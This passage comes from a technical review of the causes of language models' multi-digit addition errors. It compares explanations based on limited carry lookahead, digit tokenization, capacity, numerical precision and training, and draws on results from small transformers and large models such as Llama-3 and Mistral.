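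| Set | Hundred-thousands | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS6 | 70 | 77 | 79 | 76 | 77 | 79 |
| DS7 | 66 | 73 | 67 | 72 | 78 | 76 |
| DS8 | 65 | 72 | 48 | 63 | 69 | 74 |

The thousands digit is the weak point in DS8. In at least 24 of the 100 sums, the model got the ten-thousands digit right and the thousands digit wrong. The fall in accuracy from 79 percent in DS6 to 48 percent in DS8 is unlikely to be due to chance.

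But the model also makes many errors that have nothing to do with carries. In DS6, it got the first digit wrong in 30 percent of sums and the units digit wrong in 21 percent. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues found that the same model got every carry-free three-digit sum right, so it can add the digits. Its accuracy on the thousands digit is also 12 percentage points lower in DS7 than in DS6, although the one-column rule predicts no difference. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20.

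The experiment also has no counterpart to DS5. Such a set would contain problems in which the hundreds add to 9 without receiving a carry, such as 111,312 + 111,634 = 222,946. Without it, we cannot tell whether Llama-3 ignores the tens or uses them unreliably.

The test used for DS3 and DS5 would settle whether Llama-3-70B uses the tens. If it ignored them, its accuracies on DS8 and the missing set would add up to about 79 percent, assuming other errors were as common as in DS6, so it would get only about 31 percent right on the missing set. A much higher score would show that it uses the tens, and a noisy carry estimate like the one Wen and colleagues propose could also explain the drop in DS8.

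Sums of four three-digit numbers are harder to reconcile with the claim that the rule holds regardless of tokenization. Nearly all the answers have four digits, which Llama-3's tokenizer splits into a three-digit token and a units digit, so the token boundary falls just after the tens digit. The rule predicts no errors in the tens digit, but in the first version of their paper, Baeumel and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B got only 63.5 percent of tens digits right without an example, compared with more than 90 percent of both the hundreds and the units digits.

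A model could produce this pattern by roughly estimating the total and calculating the units digit separately. If the estimate were off by about ten, the hundreds digit would often be right but the tens digit would be wrong.

Multi-digit tokens reduce the number of places where a model has to predict a carry from digits it hasn't written yet. When adding two nine-digit numbers with random digits, a model with single-digit tokens and a one-column lookahead could get at most 68 percent of whole answers right. A model that grouped digits into tokens from the right, made no errors within tokens and looked one column beyond each token boundary could get about 86 percent right.

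### Operands shifted by a token

With longer numbers, models sometimes add digits from the wrong columns. Bie and colleagues looked for these misalignment errors in sums of two equally long numbers. They shifted one operand by up to ten places, added the numbers again, and checked whether at least the first six digits matched the model's answer.

For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011. Moving the first operand one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer beginning with 567900 counts as misaligned. Bie and colleagues estimate that a random answer would count as misaligned only about 0.002 percent of the time, but 8,624 wrong answers across all the models did.

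GPT-5 was more accurate when the operands' length was a multiple of three. At other lengths, each operand ends with a token of one or two digits. At every length, the operands' tokens line up with each other and about 60 percent of answers are one digit longer than the operands, so neither kind of mismatch described by Singh and Strouse explains the difference in accuracy. The short final token seems to lower accuracy.

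The frequency of misalignment errors rises and falls in the same three-digit cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which appear to use three-digit tokens. The cycle is absent in the Gemini 2.5 models and Gemma 3 27B, which appear to use single-digit tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shift an operand by three digits, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, so the typical shift is one token in each case.

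Multi-digit tokens can't be the basic cause of misalignment, because Bie and colleagues found more of it overall in the single-digit models, possibly because models lose track of position more easily in longer sequences. A 75-digit number takes 75 single-digit tokens but only 25 three-digit ones. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, and that mixing token lengths offsets some of the benefit. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

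### Which errors each explanation covers

Tokenization and limited lookahead mostly explain different errors:

| Error | Limited lookahead | Tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral and Gemma-2 write a wrong hundreds digit when the tens add to 9 | Explains where errors occur, but a strict one-column limit predicts too many | Can't explain it by misalignment, because every digit has its own token |
| Llama-3 misses a carry that passes through the next token | Could explain the missed carry | Explains why the error falls at a token boundary |
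| GPT-3.5 writes a wrong fourth digit when the answer is longer than the operands | Doesn't explain it, because the errors vary widely in size | Explains it, because right-aligned groups remove the error |
| A model adds an operand shifted by one token | Doesn't explain it | Explains the size of the shift, but not why single-digit models make more of these errors |

Close carry errors in models with three-digit tokens could come from limited carry lookahead, tokenization, or both. If these models fail only when a carry has to cross between tokens, their errors should fall on the answer's third digit, sixth digit, ninth digit, and so on. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes are close carry errors, so sorting its wrong answers by digit position would test this directly.

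## Capacity and training as competing explanations

A model may also make errors in addition because it lacks capacity, which can mean too few layers, too little numerical precision, too few parameters, or too little training on the relevant sums. Each of these shortages should produce its own pattern of errors.

| Shortage | Expected errors | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Missed carries in runs of 9s beyond a certain length, with column sums still correct | More layers |
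| Numerical precision | Wrong carries when the carry potential is close to a whole number, especially with many operands | More bits for each internal value |
| Parameters | Errors of many kinds, including in the units digit | A larger model with the same training |
| Relevant training | Errors on rare kinds of sum, such as those with long runs of 9s or many operands | Practice on those sums, with no change to the model's design |

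Limited capacity can also cause a short lookahead, rather than compete with it as an explanation. A model with too few layers to follow a carry through a long run of 9s would behave like one with limited lookahead. However, a model that can't add up the units digits makes errors that more lookahead wouldn't prevent.

### Working out carries in parallel

A transformer has a fixed number of layers to work with before it writes each token. If it needed a separate layer to move a carry past each column, a long enough run of 9s would always defeat it. But a sum of two numbers doesn't require this. The carry into any column can be found as follows:

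- Label every column by its own digits. A column that adds to 10 or more generates a carry, and one that adds to 9 passes a carry along.
- For each column further right, check whether it generates a carry and whether every column in between passes it along.
- If any of these checks succeeds, the incoming carry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

In 147 + 255, the units generate a carry and the tens pass it along, so the carry into the hundreds is 1. A circuit can label all the columns this way at once and then check all the carries at once, so longer numbers need more checks but not more steps.

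AC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. The circuits contain only NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

Adding an unlimited number of operands is harder because it involves counting. A circuit that can add a long list of 0s and 1s can use the total to tell whether most of them are 1s. Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky showed in 1987 that AC⁰ circuits can't solve this majority problem, so they can't add arbitrarily many numbers either. Circuits that also have majority gates can do both, and the problems they solve form a larger class called TC⁰.

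### Numerical precision

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, used these classes to work out how many bits a transformer needs for each internal value. They assumed a fixed number of layers, tokens of limited length with digits grouped from the right, and an answer without written working. They proved three main results about addition:

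- **Two numbers, fixed precision:** A transformer can add two n-digit numbers if its width grows in proportion to n².
- **Many numbers, fixed precision:** No transformer whose width grows only polynomially can add every quantity of numbers of every length.
- **Precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length:** A transformer of fixed width can add any quantity of numbers of any length.

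Feng and colleagues treat 4-bit and 8-bit formats as examples of fixed precision and 32-bit numbers as a practical example of logarithmic precision.

The negative result guarantees only that a model will fail on some sufficiently large problem, which could be far larger than any sum in these tests. It therefore doesn't explain why a language model fails to add four three-digit numbers. The difficulty also arises only when the number of operands grows without limit. A circuit can add four numbers with three two-number additions, which still takes a fixed number of steps.

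Adding four three-digit numbers is also a small problem. The tens and units columns can each add to anything from 0 to 36, so at most 37 × 37 = 1,369 combinations of column sums determine the carry into the hundreds. A model with billions of parameters could memorize the carry for every combination.

Feng and colleagues trained transformers with three and five layers. On sums of two numbers, the models stayed above 94 percent accuracy up to 32 digits, both in 32-bit precision and in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. On sums of three binary numbers, the 32-bit models were nearly perfect, but the bfloat16 models became much less accurate between 7 and 10 digits. The theorem doesn't predict this decline, because the number of operands was fixed at three.

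The decline may have to do with how the models estimated the carry. A bfloat16 number has eight significant bits. If a model kept the whole carry potential in one such number, it would lose information about distant columns at about eight binary digits, close to where the accuracy fell. This is a conjecture, since Feng and colleagues didn't examine the method their models used.

In decimal, bfloat16 would allow a lookahead of about two columns, because it can distinguish 0.99 from 1 but rounds 0.999 to 1. That limit applies to a single number, however, and a model can spread a quantity over many activations. Rounding is also too small to explain the noise that Wen and colleagues measured. Storing a value near 1 in bfloat16 changes it by at most 0.004, while they fitted a σ of about 0.05 for sums of three operands.

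Wen and colleagues suggest another link between capacity and noise. They attribute part of the noise to the limited precision of superposition, in which a network stores more quantities than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap. If they are right, a shortage of capacity could explain why distant columns are hard to use. They don't test this.

A hand-built model shows the numerical precision that an accurate carry potential requires. Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. One entry, with 36 parameters, weights digits by powers of ten, as the carry potential does, and passes with 100 percent accuracy. It uses 64-bit numbers; a 32-bit number couldn't distinguish 1 from 0.9999999999, the carry potential when ten columns in a row add to 9.

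Feng and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, comparing the normal bfloat16 version with one compressed to 4 bits. Compression reduced accuracy on every task, by nearly 20 percent on sums of three longer numbers. Accuracy fell even on sums of two numbers, which the theorems allow a low-precision model to solve. The comparison doesn't test the theorems directly, because the compression method, AWQ, lowers the precision of the stored weights, while the theorems concern limits on the values a model computes during a run.

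### Small transformers and runs of 9s

Theorems about capacity show what a model could compute with some choice of weights, but training may not produce those weights. Small transformers trained only on arithmetic give better evidence about what a model can learn.

The one-layer model that Quirke and Barez studied looks two columns ahead. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, reproduced it and compared it with 15 two-layer models. All of them write the leading digit first, so they have to predict carries. The researchers tested each model on a million sums:

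| Digits per operand | Layers | Models | Wrong answers per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 12,621 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| 7 to 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The one-layer model's error rate is close to what a two-column lookahead would produce. Suppose the test sums had random digits and the model never carried into a column when the next two columns to its right both added to 9. It would then err whenever a column that generates a carry has two columns adding to 9 immediately to its left. In a five-digit sum, this pattern can start in three places, each with a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1. That gives 13,500 errors per million, slightly more than the 12,621 in the test. A one-column lookahead would give at least 174,000.

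The example that Quirke and colleagues give fits the two-column method less well. They report that the one-layer model answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The two-column method that Quirke and Barez describe would give 0001, while a model that looked one column ahead and never carried from a 9 would give 0901. The error rate supports the two-column method, and it is stronger evidence than a single example.

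The two-layer models look much further ahead. A model with a five-column lookahead would make about 22 errors in a million random ten-digit sums, even if it guessed as well as possible, but the ten-digit model made none. Quirke and colleagues report that their models can also solve sums such as 555,555,555 + 444,444,448 = 1,000,000,003, in which the carry passes through eight columns.

These models use a version of the parallel method. They label each column "carry", "no carry" or "uncertain", where "uncertain" means that the digits add to 9. To combine the labels of two neighbouring columns, a model keeps the left label unless it is "uncertain", in which case it takes the right one. In 147 + 255, the tens column is "uncertain" and the units column is "carry", so the combined label is "carry".

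Quirke and colleagues tested this account by replacing activations in four of the models, two of which could also subtract. When they changed only the carry that decided a digit, only that digit of the answer changed. In a five-digit model, they also kept the 48 of 152 components that their analysis had identified as useful and replaced the output of the rest with averages. The model retained 94 percent of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random components instead.

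In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a similar division of labour in other small models. The first of their two layers mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second determines which columns receive a carry and adds it. Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence of the same division in three 7-billion-parameter language models.

Training on hard examples helped, but it wasn't enough for the one-layer model. Quirke and colleagues altered 60 percent of the training sums to include more of the rare difficult cases, especially columns that add to 9. Adding still more of these cases sped up the one-layer model's training but didn't reduce its final loss, the measure of error that training is designed to minimize. Extra attention heads didn't help either. The smallest design that worked had two layers with three heads each.

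The number of layers did limit these tiny models, but adding one layer was enough to overcome the limit. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and Qwen3-4B has 36, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain their errors. The results show that the transformer architecture doesn't limit a model to a short lookahead, even when it writes from left to right. They don't show that general-purpose language models use the same method, and Quirke and colleagues don't claim that they do.

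### Training on many operands

Small transformers can also learn to add many numbers. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025) trained them on sums of two to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, then tested the models on more and longer operands.

The method has the model write running totals in a scratchpad before its answer, so it never has to add more than two numbers at once. For 57 + 48 + 96, the running totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201. The model writes each one backward, as 000, 750, 501 and 102, so it can work out the units first.

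The method also gives every digit two position labels. Digits with the same place value, such as the units of every number, share one label. The other label matches each operand with the running total the model must add it to. The model can use both labels to identify which digits to add next, even in sums longer than any in its training.

With both techniques, the models could add up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits each. A version with two layers and two heads per layer had a median accuracy of at least 90 percent for every combination of length and number of operands. The larger main version, with six layers, stayed above 67 percent. Cho and colleagues also proved that a single layer with four heads is enough in principle.

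Models without the scratchpad had close to zero accuracy beyond the range of their training, but within it they learned to answer sums of up to ten numbers directly. They had about 63 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as Mistral-7B, which gets almost no ten-operand sums right.

This is evidence against blaming Mistral's failure on too few parameters, though Mistral has to use its parameters for much more than addition. Also, in the direct answer Cho and colleagues give as an example, the units come first, so the small models didn't have to predict carries. But they did have to add as many as ten digits in a single column, and Mistral has trouble with five.

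The models' attention patterns show why additional operands make direct answers harder. When adding eleven numbers without the scratchpad, a model attended to one digit from each number at each step. With the scratchpad, each attention head needed only a fixed number of digits. The pattern without the scratchpad fits Wen and colleagues' suggestion that spreading attention over more operands makes the carry estimate noisier.

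### Does a larger model help?

Gemma-2-9B is more accurate than Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that size helps, but Llama-3-70B still misses carries between tokens. Bie and colleagues found that bigger models were generally better at adding long numbers, but they doubt that scaling alone will eliminate the errors.

A larger model in a family may also have had more or different training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of parameters. Greater size also doesn't always help. Wen and colleagues fitted about the same noise to Qwen3-8B as to Qwen3-4B, although they gave the larger model slightly longer numbers.

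The strongest evidence that small models have enough capacity for addition comes from the circuits that Rivadeneira Quintero's AI agent wrote into Qwen2.5-1.5B. The original model got almost all long sums wrong. With the circuits added, it got every random test sum right, although the circuits can fail on long runs of 9s. The original errors therefore came from the trained weights rather than a lack of capacity.

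### What a half-trained model gets wrong

If too little training causes the errors, they should resemble those of a model partway through learning. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) tracked how small transformers learn to add four numbers between 0 and 999, which is nearly the same task as the four-operand sums that Baeumel and colleagues tested.

The models learned the thousands digit first, then each lower digit in turn, ending with the units. The order was the same in models of about 10, 20 and 100 million parameters, and in Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the task.

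One explanation is that training first picks up the simplest correlations, such as that a large hundreds digit in one operand makes a large thousands digit in the answer more likely. A single tens digit gives no clue to the tens digit of the answer, because the other three operands are random. That digit becomes informative only once the model can predict something about the carry from the tens to the hundreds.

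They tested this on models that wrote the units digit first, by excluding the thousands digit from the training signal. The error rate on the three lower digits then stayed at about 90 percent, no better than random guessing. Learning the leading digit therefore seems to enable the models to learn the others.

A half-trained model should get high digits right more often than low ones, whereas the units digit should be the easiest if limited lookahead were the cause of the errors. In sums of five operands, Mistral and Gemma-7B got the hundreds digit right far more often than the units digit, so too little training explains their results better than limited lookahead.

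Llama-3-8B didn't follow this pattern in sums of four operands, where it did worse on the tens digit than on the hundreds or the units.

Models can also lose track of the operands. Zhao and colleagues gave ten open language models word problems with as many as six extra clauses, each adding another number to the sum. All ten became less accurate as the problems grew. They often left out a number or counted it twice, and these mistakes don't involve carries.

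### Practice on carry chains

A model's lookahead could also be short because it was trained on too few examples that need a longer one. Each additional column of lookahead makes undecided carries ten times rarer, so it corrects only a tenth as many errors as the column before it. Ordinary text therefore provides little training signal for long lookahead.

Quirke and Barez suggest that their one-layer model had too little capacity to handle every case, so it learned to handle common carries and dealt only partly with the rarer runs of 9s.

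Comparing models with the same design but different training would separate the effects of training from those of capacity. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B did better than the original on two-operand sums, but the two versions received different prompts.

Further training doesn't always change how a model represents carries. Dalton compared Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after supervised training on example answers and after later reinforcement learning. Probes could decode carries from the activations about equally well at both stages. But when Dalton copied activations between the sums in 64 pairs with different carries, the model never produced the complete answer that the new carry required. Those runs included written reasoning, so the result may not apply to direct answers.

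The most useful experiment would be to fine-tune a general-purpose model on carry chains. None of these studies did that. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 60,000 problems for each task, but they chose the problems by length and not by runs of 9s. Researchers could instead train Mistral on sums with one to three consecutive columns that add to 9, then test it on longer runs. The possible results would have different explanations:

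- **High accuracy on runs of every length:** The model had enough capacity and lacked practice.
- **High accuracy only up to three columns:** Training extended a fixed lookahead but didn't teach a general method.
- **Low accuracy even on runs of one to three:** A lack of capacity becomes more likely, as with the one-layer model that extra practice didn't fix.

The test sums should include both runs that receive a carry and runs that don't. Otherwise, a model could score well by learning to carry whenever it sees a 9.

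### Writing the units first

A model that writes the units first doesn't need to look ahead, because it has already processed the column that each carry comes from. It doesn't need to store the carry either, since Kim and No point out that it can be inferred from the previous digit of the answer. For example, if a column's digits add to 9, a 0 in the answer means that the column received a carry and passed it on, while a 9 means that no carry came in or went out.

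The same reasoning works for up to ten operands. In 168 + 275 + 159 = 602, the tens digits add to 18 and the answer has a 0 in the tens place. The carry from the units must therefore be 2, which brings the tens total to 20 and carries 2 into the hundreds. With eleven operands, the incoming carry can be as large as 10, and a carry of 10 leaves the same last digit as a carry of 0.

Reversing the digit order makes addition possible for extremely small models. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a transformer with five parameters for AdderBoard. The transformer passed all 10,010 tests, and it computes carries only by reading the digits it has already written. This works only if the units come first, since a model starting with the leading digit has no earlier digits to read. AdderBoard's rules allow reversed digits, so a high score isn't evidence of lookahead.

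Researchers also use reversed digits in training. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) includes both normal and reversed addition in its exercises, and notes that carries move in the direction the model writes only when the digits are reversed. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found normal digit order worse for training.

Answers written in reverse, lowest digit first, aren't always easier to learn. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to add four numbers, the models that wrote the leading digit first learned faster overall. The models with reversed answers still learned the high digits first, even though they wrote them last. Learning speed is therefore a poor measure of whether limited lookahead causes a trained model's errors.

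A better test would compare the errors that remain in each order after training, as Kim and No did with their small diffusion models. Writing the units first removed all of the PUMA model's errors but few of the PAPL model's.

The same test could work for Mistral or Gemma-2 after enough fine-tuning for them to write answers with the digits reversed, such as 204 for 147 + 255. Sums without carries would show whether the models had learned the new format. If errors on DS3 and DS5 then disappeared, the need to predict carries would have caused them. That result wouldn't distinguish a one-column lookahead from a noisy estimate of all the columns, because the reversed order removes the need for either. If Mistral still got half of the units digits wrong in sums of five numbers, it would need practice at adding up a column, whichever digit it wrote first.
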